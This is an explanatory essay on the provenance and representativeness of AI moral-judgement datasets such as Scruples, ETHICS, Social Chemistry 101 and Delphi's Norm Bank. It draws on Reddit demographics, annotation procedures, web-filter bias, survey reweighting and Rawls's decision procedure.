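# Whose morality do internet-derived value datasets represent?

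## How web posts become moral data for AI

A moral dataset pairs situations or actions with judgements of right, wrong or acceptable. Researchers use these datasets to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to predict moral judgements, or to test how well systems predict them. The most reused datasets date from 2020 and 2021, and much of their raw material comes from r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. Paid online workers, called annotators, wrote or chose most of the judgements, or labels, in these datasets.

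It is not obvious whose moral views such data represent, because people at every stage of producing them can change what a model classifies as rude or acceptable. Someone posts a story and other users judge it. Researchers select which stories and verdicts to keep, annotators write labels, and a later team may merge several datasets.

### How the forum works

An AITA post has a title and a story, and usually ends with the author asking whether they were in the wrong. Titles start with "AITA" if the event happened, or "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") if the author is only thinking about doing something. Other users answer in the comments with a short code. YTA ("you're the asshole") means the author is in the wrong, and NTA ("not the asshole") means the other party is. ESH ("everyone sucks here") means everybody is in the wrong, NAH ("no assholes here") means nobody is, and INFO means the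 commenter needs to know more.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) reproduces a typical post. A salesperson in an insurance company's uniform knocked at the poster's door. The poster said "Sorry, not interested" and shut it, which a friend thought was rude. All seven commenters who gave a verdict sided with the poster. The dataset records their votes as seven judgements that the salesperson was in the wrong. The forum formally defines NTA that way, though some of the seven may have meant only that the poster had done nothing bad.

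To build Scruples, the researchers collected posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and discarded much of the material. In a hand-checked sample, 56% of posts and a fifth of comments were unusable, for reasons such as deletion or brevity. Only direct replies to a post counted as votes, which makes the votes more independent of one another. People sometimes edit their posts after reading the replies, so the researchers recovered the original wording from a bot that saves it. The final dataset has 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgements. A few stories have a very large number of judgements, but the median is eight. The judges also tend to side with the person who wrote the post. In the portion of the data for which Lourie and colleagues give a breakdown, 54% of votes blame the other party and 30% blame the writer.

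### Four datasets and their judges

Scruples keeps the votes on each story as a distribution, so disagreement among readers remains visible. Its second part, Dilemmas, uses judgments from paid workers rather than the forum's users. The researchers took short descriptions of actions from the post titles, paired them at random and asked five workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one of the 10,000 pairs, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The workers first had to pass a screening that scored their reliability by how much they agreed with one another. This will exclude careless workers, but it may also exclude a few careful ones with unusual views.

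Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, took the opposite approach to disagreement. Their dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote nearly all of it. The commonsense part combines 10,000 short scenarios by these workers with 11,000 long ones from AITA. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) quotes both kinds. One pair of short scenarios contrasts painting a room red with Alex's favourite paint and doing so with Alex's blood. In a long scenario, a poster asks whether it was wrong to press a sister to answer their mother's calls after a month-long quarrel.

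People might disagree about the second case, but a post could enter the main set only if at least 100 users had voted and 95% or more of them agreed. The researchers also removed highly political or sexual posts. They had other workers relabel each worker-written scenario and dropped those with low agreement. About a thousand AITA stories with split votes went into a separate test of whether models can detect controversy. A model trained on the main set alone therefore gets almost no examples of disagreement.

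For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) used situations from AITA but not the forum's verdicts. They collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from four sources: 32,000 titles from r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions; 30,000 titles from AITA; 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories by online workers; and 12,000 headlines from the archive of Dear Abby, an American advice column. About three-fifths of the situations come from Reddit. Paid workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb about it, producing 292,000 in total. Each rule is a one-sentence norm, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The researchers said they were targeting the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America.

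*Moral Stories*, also from 2020, uses scenarios written by workers instead of forum posts. Under its instructions, a worker starts from a norm and writes a short story around it: a situation, an intention, one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, and a consequence for each. If the norm concerns tipping, for instance, the intention should be something like paying for a meal. Workers are also told to think of situations they are likely to meet or hear about in daily life, so their own surroundings shape the scenario as well as the label.

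| Data | Who supplied the situations | Who supplied the judgements | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, stories | AITA posters | AITA commenters | 32,766 stories |
| Scruples, Dilemmas | AITA posters (actions from titles) | Paid workers | 10,000 pairs |
| ETHICS, long commonsense cases | AITA posters | AITA voters, at 95% agreement or more | 11,000 cases |
| ETHICS, the rest | Paid workers | Paid workers | about 120,000 examples |
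| Social Chemistry 101 | Reddit posters, story writers, an advice column | Paid workers | 104,000 situations, 292,000 rules |
| Moral Stories | Paid workers | Paid workers | 144,000 items in the later Norm Bank |

### One title, from the forum to a model

In slides about their dataset, Social Chemistry, Forbes and colleagues follow one AITA title, "asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex", through the process. The poster chose that wording and the angle it gives the story. On the forum, commenters would have read the full story and voted. Social Chemistry used only the title, with "AITA for" removed.

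Paid workers then annotated the title. Some marked the people in it other than the narrator, here the boyfriend; the researchers added a narrator to every situation by default. Others wrote rules of thumb, with instructions to explain good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement, make sense without the story, and be general enough to apply elsewhere. One rule for this title is that a person may ask a partner to stop doing something uncomfortable. Another is that "It's not right to tell another person who to spend time with". These two rules support opposite conclusions, and the dataset keeps both. A rule aimed at the boyfriend is that he should make sure his partner does not feel less important than his ex. No worker had to decide whether this narrator was right, and without the story none could have done so with much confidence.

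Next, workers gave each rule twelve labels, such as how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, how much cultural pressure surrounds it and what share of people would probably agree. They labelled the rule for the boyfriend as good, legal, widely accepted and under strong cultural pressure. On the good-or-bad label, workers had to record the judgement already in the rule, even if they disagreed with it. They could signal disagreement only by guessing that fewer people would share the view. Each labelled rule therefore combines one worker's opinion with a different worker's estimate of public opinion.

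One of the twelve labels comes from moral foundations theory, a psychological scheme that sorts moral concerns into kinds. Social Chemistry uses five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). Workers could tick several or none. The rule for the boyfriend falls under care and loyalty, while a rule against urinating in a public pool falls under sanctity. The scheme matters to whose morality a dataset represents because groups stress different concerns. When Forbes and colleagues had their model generate rules for 50,000 news headlines, the rules for headlines from left-leaning outlets involved care and fairness slightly more often, and those for headlines from right-leaning outlets involved loyalty and sanctity slightly more often. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, reports objections that the theory's list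 of foundations is arbitrary and centred on Europe and the United States.

Researchers who combined existing datasets were the last to handle the title. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) merged Social Chemistry, ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Bias Frames, a dataset on offensive posts, into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a "moral textbook" of 1.7 million judgements. Their later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, lists 1.5 million items from Social Chemistry, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames and 21,000 from ETHICS. Nearly nine-tenths of the collection therefore comes from Social Chemistry's rules of thumb.

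Processing expands 292,000 rules into 1.5 million items. For the rule about telling people whom to spend time with, it turns the action into a query and the "bad" label into a negative class, and keeps "it's not right" as the written answer. Other items add the original situation for context or rephrase the action as a question. A separate procedure generates a reversed version of the whole rule ("it's right to tell another person...") and trains the model to agree with the original and reject the reversal. One worker's sentence can thus enter the training data in several forms, some of them generated automatically.

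Delphi is the system that learned from all this. Its makers took UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and further training on commonsense questions, and trained it on the Norm Bank. Delphi takes a short description and returns a verdict. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, it answers "ignoring a phone call from my friend" with "it's rude", but changes this to "it's reasonable" when told that the two have just had a fight. An earlier model by Forbes and colleagues, trained on Social Chemistry alone, shows that a model's output can differ from what an annotator would write. For "paying off my husband's loans without asking", the worker's rule was that one should help a partner financially. The model's rule, that partners should agree on how to handle the family's money, casts doubt on the same act.

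Delphi matched the annotators' labels on 92.8% of examples held back from training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. These scores measure agreement with the people who labelled the Norm Bank, whom Jiang and colleagues describe as mainly educated, white workers in the United States. The researchers defend learning from ordinary people's judgements with an argument from the philosopher John Rawls. They also put Delphi online, where the public sent it more than four million queries. They used some 78,000 of these, newly labelled by workers, to train a revised version, so visitors to the site also had some influence on the data.

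AITA's voters are missing from that list. Social Chemistry did not use their votes, and the Norm Bank took only the short, worker-written scenarios from ETHICS. Scruples is among the wider set of sources that the Delphi team unified, but not among the four behind the 1.7 million items. On this accounting, the forum supplied many of Delphi's situations but none of the verdicts in the Norm Bank. Descriptions of Delphi as an AI that learned its morals from Reddit are therefore wrong, and the distinction matters to every later argument about whose views Delphi reflects.

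### Purpose-built data and general web text

Delphi is small and old by the standards of 2026, but it is useful here because its developers documented the whole chain. Current chatbots instead learn most of what they know in pre-training, by predicting text across an enormous corpus, much of it from the web, with no moral labels attached. AITA threads may well be in that corpus, even if nobody chose them as moral lessons. In post-training, developers adjust the model with human ratings, written principles or examples. Purpose-built moral datasets enter at this stage or serve only as tests. Hendrycks and colleagues intended ETHICS to measure moral knowledge and thought it too small to instil any.

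The two routes can carry different people's views. Knowing who labelled Social Chemistry is not enough to tell where a chatbot got its opinions, and if a chatbot has American opinions, they may have come from something other than moral datasets.

Researchers still use the older datasets. In July 2026, *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai) merged ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and a 2025 dataset called UniMoral into training material for instruction tuning, a form of post-training on pairs of requests and suitable responses. All three datasets draw on AITA. ETHICS has no moral-foundation ratings, and Social Chemistry has no labels for duty or virtue, so Zeng and Mai trained a small language model to predict the missing labels. Some of the "human" judgements in the merged dataset are therefore the model's predictions of what the earlier annotators would have said.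 *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) also uses ETHICS, along with the Norm Bank.

Moral datasets often reuse earlier ones. Clausen and colleagues examined 45 datasets for assessing moral judgement in language models and traced the great majority back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101. Their table groups 27 of them, including the general-knowledge exam MMLU, as derived from one another. A later dataset that contains part of an earlier one can look like independent confirmation of it.

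### Describing, prescribing and representing

Arguments about these data often depend on the difference between descriptive statements, which report what people judge to be right, and normative statements, which say what is right. For example, "All seven commenters sided with the person who shut the door" is descriptive, while "Shutting the door was fine" is normative and could be false even if all seven believed it. The Scruples, Social Chemistry and Delphi papers all present their work as descriptive. Yet Delphi gives answers of the form "it's rude" without saying who thinks so, and users can easily take them as rulings. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and describe their commonsense task as a test of knowledge of what should be, though its labels record what workers and Reddit voters thought. Clausen and colleagues could not establish whether three of the 45 datasets in their survey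 were meant to be descriptive or normative.

If the data are descriptive, they describe the morality of particular people. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which supply most of the participants in psychological research. ETHICS is a WEIRD dataset in this sense because its workers were in three rich English-speaking countries, and adding another hundred thousand examples from the same workers would not change that.

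Whether such a dataset can still represent people elsewhere depends on the meaning of "represent", which has at least three senses in this debate. In the statistical sense, a dataset represents a population if its contributors are a fair sample of it. Suppose a polling firm asks a random sample of Norwegian adults whether it is wrong to skip a brother's wedding, 55% say yes, and the dataset stores only the label "wrong". The sample is fair, but 45% of those asked disagree with the label.

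Representation by agreement fails for those 45%. A dataset or model represents a group in this sense to the extent that its judgements match the group's, whoever produced them. This can also succeed where sampling fails. The ETHICS team took no scenarios from India, but Indian annotators who took the commonsense test gave answers that matched 93.9% of the labels. The dataset therefore represents these annotators fairly well by agreement, at least on the test cases, which the team had already filtered for clarity.

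Representation by authority is a political idea. A dataset represents a group in this sense only if the group has authorised it or can hold its makers to account. An elected parish council that adopts a code of conduct represents the parish, even if the councillors are older than most parishioners and many parishioners dislike one of the rules. A model that matched every AITA user's verdict on every post would still have no authority to represent the forum, because the forum's users never appointed its builders and cannot dismiss them.

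People have given four main answers to the question of whose morality these datasets represent. The first is that they represent a narrow group of young, educated English speakers, the kind who post on Reddit and do piecework online. The second is that they reflect a moral sense that most people share, at least about everyday cases such as lying, stealing and helping a friend. The third is that they represent the researchers and annotators who chose the situations, wrote the rules and decided which disagreements to discard. The fourth is that they represent nobody in particular, because combining fragments from so many people produces a set of judgements that no person or community holds.

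## The view that the data speak for a young, educated, English-speaking minority

This view rests on three premises. First, the people who write on the web, and on Reddit in particular, are an unrepresentative sample of humanity. Second, moral judgement varies with the traits that make them unrepresentative, so that the young, for example, judge some conduct differently from the old. Third, datasets contain the judgements of the people who happened to write, and models trained on those datasets learn the same judgements. If all three premises hold, a model trained on AITA, or on web text in general, learns the morals of a young, educated, English-speaking minority.

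Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) argue in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* that AI systems take on the dominant values of whichever culture produces most of the training data and models. They identify that culture as the Western, English-speaking world. They add that only half the world's population has internet access, and that most of those people are relatively young.

The premises can fail separately. A forum with too few people over 65 will still reflect the public's view of a stolen bicycle if old and young agree about theft, but it may misrepresent views on whether a grown son owes his mother a weekly phone call. National surveys do find wide gaps between countries on some moral questions. The premise that datasets inherit their contributors' views can also fail. Even if AITA's voters had all been nineteen, their votes would not have shaped any label in Social Chemistry,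 because paid workers wrote its rules. The posters' age would still matter, because they chose what to write about. The premise that contributors are a skewed sample is the easiest to check, since pollsters and journalists have been counting Reddit users for years.

### Who is on AITA

Vice's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’ This Is Who Decides* provides the closest look at the forum itself. It reports a survey that a journalist ran with the moderators' help in August 2019, four months after the last posts in Scruples. Over 15,000 people completed the survey, about 1.5% of the forum's subscribers, and the journalist deleted a few obvious bots and trolls.

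About 68% of respondents were in North America, 22% in Europe, and about 10% elsewhere. Over 80% were white. Most were young, with 77% aged 18 to 34 and over 10% under 18. Only 3.4% were 45 or over. Just under 70% had never married, although the forum's users also judge other people's marriages.

Of the respondents, 40% called themselves left-wing, 22% centre-left and 12.6% far left. On social issues 83% called themselves slightly to very liberal, and on economic issues 60% called themselves liberal. Over 35% were atheists and another 30% were agnostics, and 65% never attended religious services. More than a quarter had grown up Catholic, but only 4.1% still were. Under 15% were Christians of any kind, 1% were Muslim and less than 1% were Hindu. Worldwide, roughly one person in four is Muslim and one in seven is Hindu.

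The respondents also took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people say how far they agree with statements such as that chastity is an important virtue. Three of the thirty questions were left out by mistake. Respondents gave most weight to harm (the foundation that Social Chemistry calls care) and fairness, and least to purity, which is the usual pattern among people who call themselves liberal. These results are more useful than the age and location figures because they measure moral outlook directly. But they don't show how respondents would judge a particular story, since someone who gives purity little weight in the abstract may still judge a roommate's kitchen habits harshly.

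Vice gives no figures on education, so the word "educated" in the name of this view needs support from elsewhere.

The 15,000 respondents were volunteers, and their number does not make them typical, so the survey's percentages can't be assumed to be accurate to within about one point, as they would be for a random sample of that size. For example, 63% of respondents identified as female, although Reddit is usually thought of as mostly male. Morris, in *Who's on Reddit?*, described the respondents to an early volunteer survey of 32,000 Reddit users as overwhelmingly young and male. In Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, a table whose overall figure for Reddit matches Pew's for 2021, 23% of American men and 12% of women use the site, which means about two-thirds of American users were men.

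Vice gives several reasons to doubt the survey's results. Women tend to complete surveys more often than men. Marc Beaulac, a moderator, suspected that the angry teenage boys he often dealt with had skipped this one. Some respondents also gave joke answers in the "other" box on the gender question, including one who claimed to be a washing machine.

If women were only a third of AITA's subscribers, as they were among American Reddit users at the time, they would have had to be more than three times as likely as men to fill in the form to reach 63% of respondents. If subscribers were evenly split, women would have had to be about 1.7 times as likely, which is easier to believe. So AITA probably had a much larger share of women than Reddit did, whether or not they were a majority, and figures for Reddit as a whole are a poor guide to the forum.

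In the same Pew table, 17% of white Americans, 17% of Black Americans and 14% of Hispanic Americans used Reddit, so its American users were not much whiter than the country. Yet the AITA sample was over 80% white, perhaps partly because it included Europeans and Canadians. Differences in who answers surveys, or in who likes this forum, may also have contributed.

Researchers can check posters' age and sex without recruiting volunteers, because people who post for advice on Reddit often state both in the story. Ghosh, Rihn and Chua (2021) developed a method for extracting such details from the top 1,000 posts on AITA and on another advice forum, r/relationships. The method covers posters who would never fill in a questionnaire, but it is less useful for commenters, who judge the stories and seldom have a reason to give their age.

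### Reddit's users by age, schooling and country

For Gottfried and Park's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), the American polling organisation Pew sampled households at random instead of relying on volunteers. Its contractor wrote to 18,800 households from the postal service's list of addresses, and 5,022 adults answered. Of these, 26% said they used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, although the two figures are hard to compare exactly because the survey switched from telephone interviews to web and paper forms.

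The survey supports both "young" and "educated", at least for the United States. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) reports from the same data that roughly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 use Reddit. About four in ten college graduates use it, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Democrats are more likely to use it than Republicans, and men more likely than women.

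These figures give the share of each group that uses Reddit, so they don't show the make-up of Reddit's users. The nearest recent figures on that make-up are in Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025), which describes Americans who regularly get news on the site. They are a subset of Reddit's users, and probably a keen one. The table compares them with the AITA respondents.

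| | AITA respondents, August 2019 | Americans who regularly get news on Reddit, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 63% | 32% |
| White | over 80% | 54% |
| Younger people | 77% aged 18 to 34 | 39% aged 18 to 29, 46% aged 30 to 49 |
| Older people | 3.4% aged 45 or over | 13% aged 50 to 64, 2% aged 65 or over |
| Left of centre | about 75% | 63% Democrats or leaning that way |
| College degree | no figure | 41% |

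Age is the strongest skew in both columns. People over 65 are about a fifth of American adults but 2% of these news readers. Education is less skewed than the argument suggests, since 41% of the readers have a degree, compared with a little over a third of American adults.

There is much less data on users outside the United States. Reddit's *Letter to shareholders* (2026) counts an average of 53.2 million daily visitors in the United States in the second quarter of 2026 and 77.1 million in all other countries together, without listing them separately. The American share was 41%, down from 46% a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports that the total was again 130.3 million in the third quarter, and that the company warned it could fall by more than a tenth before the end of the year because search engines were sending fewer people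 to the site.

Reddit's wider audience does not necessarily make it more representative of the world, because visitors who are not logged in can read threads but cannot vote or comment. PPC Land reports 77.7 million logged-out visitors a day in the second quarter, compared with 52.6 million logged-in visitors, and the logged-out group was growing about four times as fast. Some of the foreign audience reads machine translations of threads that other people wrote in English. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, cited a decline in such translated pages as one reason international traffic had become unstable.

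Reagle's (2025) *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* cites a 2021 estimate that 97% of posts and comments are in English, with most of the rest in a few European languages. Some of the English comments will come from outside the US and Britain, from cities such as Lagos or Bangalore, but the 2019 survey suggests that few of those on AITA do.

Reagle also notes that scholars usually treat advice-giving as a middle-class, Anglo-American newspaper genre. Dear Abby, one of the sources for Social Chemistry, is among the genre's most famous examples. The column probably added some older letter-writers, but it did not extend the dataset beyond the culture that Reddit already covered.

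### Most comments come from a few people

Accurate demographic data on AITA's subscribers would still not describe the people who judge the stories, because many subscribers never comment. Just over half of the respondents in the Vice survey had never posted or commented. Another 32% had commented at some time, 14% commented "sometimes" and 3.6% "frequently". When asked their main reason for visiting, 43% said they liked to consider moral scenarios privately and 39% found the posts entertaining. Only about 7% mainly enjoyed passing judgement, whether in private or in a comment, and 2.7% came mainly to help the person who had posted.

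A small group of frequent commenters could write most of AITA's verdicts. If 1,000 subscribers divided as the survey's respondents did, 320 would have commented at some time, 140 would comment sometimes, and 36 would comment frequently. Vice did not ask how many comments people leave, but suppose the three groups leave one, ten and a hundred each per year. They would then write 320, 1,400 and 3,600 comments, so fewer than 4% of the subscribers would produce about two-thirds of the verdicts. Web designers have a similar rule of thumb, popularized by the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen in 2006, that 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute a little, and 1% write most of the content. The real figures for AITA may well be closer to Nielsen's than to the survey's, since people who never comment are also less likely to answer a long questionnaire.

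The most visible judgement on an AITA post also tends to come from someone who was awake, online and watching for new posts within a quarter of an hour of its appearance. A bot gives each post its official verdict after 18 hours, but the comment that ends up on top appears, on average, 14.5 minutes after the post, according to *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of forum statistics on Reagle's website that covers the five months from November 2022. The average post drew 140 comments in that period. When a story is posted in the American evening, this timing rules out most of Europe, where it is the middle of the night. Moderators also reduced the pool of judges by banning 30,590 users over the five months, according to the same page, which lists about 45,000 judged posts for that period.

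This applies most directly to Scruples, whose story verdicts are commenters' votes. The eight or so people behind a typical verdict are a sample of frequent commenters, and several of them may also vote on the next story. The dataset can therefore contain far fewer independent moral opinions than judgements.

Popular stories are then repeated elsewhere. Reddit named AITA its most-viewed community of 2022, and Reagle describes dozens of podcasts, blogs and video channels that retell its posts, as well as other Reddit forums that compile them. Training data drawn from across the web can therefore include one person's account of a family quarrel several times.

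### Wikipedia, Common Crawl and quality filters

General-purpose chatbots learn from much more than Reddit, so the claim about skewed contributors applies to them only if it holds for the web at large. Wikipedia is a standard part of their training data. When the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, surveyed editors in 2011, fewer than one in ten were women. The typical editor was about thirty, had a degree and lived in Europe or the United States. Women's share has been higher in later surveys, though still under a fifth. Wikipedia's skew thus resembles AITA's in age and region, but its gender skew is roughly the reverse. Mixing the two sources would offset some of the gender imbalance but would not represent people missing from both, such as a retired farmer in Bihar.

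The largest source is usually Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name has been collecting for years. By the non-profit's own counts, English is the main language of a little over 40% of the pages in recent crawls. Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese and Spanish each account for around 4% to 6%. Hindi, which some 600 million people speak, accounts for about 0.2%.

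The text a developer trains on can be even more lopsided. Benkler and colleagues report that OpenAI's training text was 93% English and that 60% of it came from a filtered version of Common Crawl. These figures are for GPT-3, from 2020. If English makes up less than half of the crawl, then most of that model's tilt towards English came from OpenAI's choices about what to keep.

One of those choices was a quality filter. Most of a raw crawl is advertising, menus and junk, and nobody can sort billions of pages by hand. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained a simple classifier to distinguish text they trusted from a random selection of the crawl. The trusted text consisted of Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three net upvotes. The researchers then scored every page in the crawl by how much it resembled the trusted text and kept mostly high-scoring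 pages. Reddit's users thus unknowingly helped decide which pages from the rest of the web the model would learn from.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues tested what such a filter favours. They rebuilt it and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, which suited the test because the writers are similar in age and each school's location is public. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass as high quality. The scores bore little relation to other standards of quality, such as whether a news source was factually reliable.

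Developers have since used many other filters, but the experiment shows how filtering web text can increase a skew in a model's training data without anyone intending it. It is harder to tell how much this changes a model's moral views, because the filter responded to how people write, and a well-edited sermon against divorce could score as highly as a well-edited defence of it. Text from poorer districts would still be removed more often, along with whatever moral outlook goes with it.

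### What reweighting can and cannot correct

Pollsters also get lopsided samples, and they correct them by giving some people's answers more weight than others'. Researchers could in principle do the same with data from a forum.

Suppose 1,000 adults on an advice forum vote on whether a man was wrong to miss his father's birthday dinner for a concert. Forty of them are 45 or over, matching the share of about 4% among adults in the AITA survey. If 30% of the 960 younger voters and 60% of the 40 older voters say he was wrong, there are 288 + 24 = 312 votes against him, or 31.2%.

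Among all American adults, roughly 45% are under 45 and 55% are older. To match the country, each vote gets a weight equal to its age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

- younger voters: 0.45 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.47
- older voters: 0.55 ÷ 0.04 = 13.75

The corrected result is 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 60% = 46.5%. Weighting by age has moved the answer by 15 points.

The weighting makes the result less precise, because forty people now determine more than half of it. If four of them changed their minds, the result would move by 5.5 points. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 129, so the 1,000 votes give no more precision than 129 from an evenly balanced sample.

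The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes older people on the forum think like older people in general, and they may not. A 60-year-old who spends evenings reading about strangers' quarrels on Reddit is unusual for that age. Suppose a national poll would find that 40% of younger adults and 80% of older ones blame the son. The true figure is then 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 80% = 62%. The corrected forum result is still 15.5 points too low, and it wrongly suggests that most people don't blame the son.

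No choice of age weights can reliably fix this, because weights change how much each age group's forum members count but not their opinions. The remaining error is the gap between forum members and everyone else within each group, multiplied by the group's share of the population and summed: 0.45 × (−10) + 0.55 × (−20) = −15.5. It disappears only if, within each group, joining the forum is unrelated to how a person would vote, or if the gaps happen to cancel out.

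Weighting by education, religion and politics as well would narrow the gap to the extent that those traits explain why people join, but often they explain only some of it. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* describes a 2025 survey of 1,509 adults from a panel that the company recruits partly online. Verasight weighted the answers by age, race, sex, income, education, region and whether people lived in a metropolitan area. It still estimated that 45% of Americans use Reddit, while Pew estimated 26% in the same year with a similar question. Pew also weights its answers, but it recruits from random addresses, and nearly half of its respondents replied on paper. The most likely explanation for most of the difference is that people who join online panels spend more time online than others of the same age and schooling.

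Some evidence suggests that people's reasons for taking part in AITA are related to their moral outlook. Daniel Relihan, a doctoral student in psychology who analysed the survey for Vice, found that respondents who scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say they enjoyed judging others in public, while those who scored higher on harm and fairness were more likely to say they enjoyed helping people with real dilemmas. Relihan warned that these were simple correlations with no controls. If they hold up, the people who give verdicts may be somewhat more traditional than the liberal readers who answered the survey, and a correction based on the survey's demographics would not account for this difference. Such a correction is not possible for Scruples anyway, because Reddit comments show a username and a time but not the writer's age.

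## The view that the data capture a shared moral sense

The skew in who posts and labels matters less if other people would have given the same answers, as supporters of the second view expect for ordinary cases. Delphi, the system trained on the Norm Bank, classes "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. On this view, a teacher in Nairobi or a retired farmer in Bihar would judge these cases the same way as the workers in the United States who labelled the data. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "shared human values" in the title of their paper on ETHICS, but the Delphi team gives the fullest defence of the view.

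### Rawls's procedure, at scale

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving a machine moral judgement. In the top-down approach, designers write principles, such as the Golden Rule, for the machine to apply. In the bottom-up approach, they collect people's judgements of particular cases, and the machine learns patterns from them.

Jiang and colleagues prefer the bottom-up approach for two reasons. Machines handle abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Designers who write the rules also have to choose which principles to consider, so their own morals enter at the start. They have less to decide if they gather many people's views on simple, familiar cases instead. The team accepts that it still made some value-laden choices.

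They trace this method to a 1951 paper by John Rawls, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". Rawls proposed collecting people's judgements of particular cases, then looking for principles that would lead anyone who applied them consistently to the same judgements. Those principles could then help with cases that people find hard.

Suppose people say it is wrong to ignore a boss's phone call during working hours, but fine to ignore it in the evening or during a meeting. One principle that fits all three judgements is that employees owe an answer only when the boss can reasonably expect one. The principle also applies to new cases, such as a call during a funeral.

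In 1951, nobody could have collected moral judgements on thousands of cases and found the pattern in them. About fifty years later, cognitive scientists tried small versions of this procedure in the laboratory. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the same procedure on a much larger scale, with online workers supplying the judgements and a neural network finding the pattern.

### Whose judgements Rawls would have counted

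Rawls proposed to consult only "competent judges", people of at least average intelligence who know the relevant facts, weigh reasons on both sides, try to allow for their own biases and can imagine the interests of everyone involved. He would count their judgements only if the judge had nothing to gain or lose, had looked into the facts after both sides had a fair chance to speak, and felt certain of the answer.

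AITA's voters meet some of these conditions. They don't know the people in the story, and the quarrels are mostly real, but the voters hear only one side. The workers who wrote Social Chemistry's rules knew even less, since they never saw the full story. Scruples screened its paid workers by how well they agreed with one another, which is a poor test of fairness or open-mindedness.

Defenders can reply that competence matters little for simple cases, because many sensible answers will outweigh one worker's careless one. This reply holds for mistakes that differ from person to person, but if most workers share a prejudice, adding more workers won't remove it.

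Rawls's conditions help defenders answer the complaint about demographics. He refused to define competence by race or class, and his procedure doesn't require a representative sample. Fifty thoughtful people from one town could be acceptable judges even though they don't represent humanity. But this defence requires someone to check that the judges are competent. A purely descriptive project could skip that check if it had a fair sample of the people it claims to describe. The Norm Bank has neither competent judges in Rawls's sense nor a fair sample of any country.

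Rawls also wanted explicit principles that competent judges could criticise and freely accept, which Delphi doesn't produce. The pattern it learned is spread across the parameters of a neural network, so people can dispute its verdicts but can't read the principle behind them.

By 1971, in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls thought judgements about cases were not enough. He argued that ethics has to "work from both ends": people sometimes revise a principle that conflicts with a firm judgement, and sometimes give up a judgement that conflicts with a principle. Jiang and colleagues agree, and say that Delphi covers only the bottom-up half.

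The researchers gave Delphi 8,094 statements that assign rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to 213 groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore reflect how the world is rather than what annotators thought was right.

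The team tried two corrections. One was the revised version trained on website visitors' queries, many of them about race, gender and other identities. It rejected 0.7% of the statements instead of 1.3%. The other combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Jiang and colleagues say that they don't endorse Gert's theory and that other rules would have worked too. But the researchers chose the rules, the queries and the human-rights standard, so the bottom-up method reduced their moral input only until they saw a need to correct the crowd's judgments.

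### Are intuitions stable across groups?

The case for a shared moral sense draws on experimental philosophy as well as Rawls. Researchers in this field put philosophers' thought experiments to ordinary people. Jiang and colleagues write that intuitions in this research are "surprisingly stable across demographic groups", echoing the title of a 2021 paper by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. If judgements vary little between groups, a narrow set of judges is enough to represent them.

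Knobe argued that the larger body of later work shows intuitions to be similar across cultures and genders, contrary to what early studies had suggested, and that even unexpected effects found in one group tend to appear in others. One example comes from Knobe's best-known experiment, from 2003, in which participants judged a company chairman who approved a profitable programme without caring about its effect on the environment. When the effect was harmful, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but when it was beneficial, only 23% said that the chairman had helped it intentionally. Later studies found the same asymmetry among Hindi speakers and in young children.

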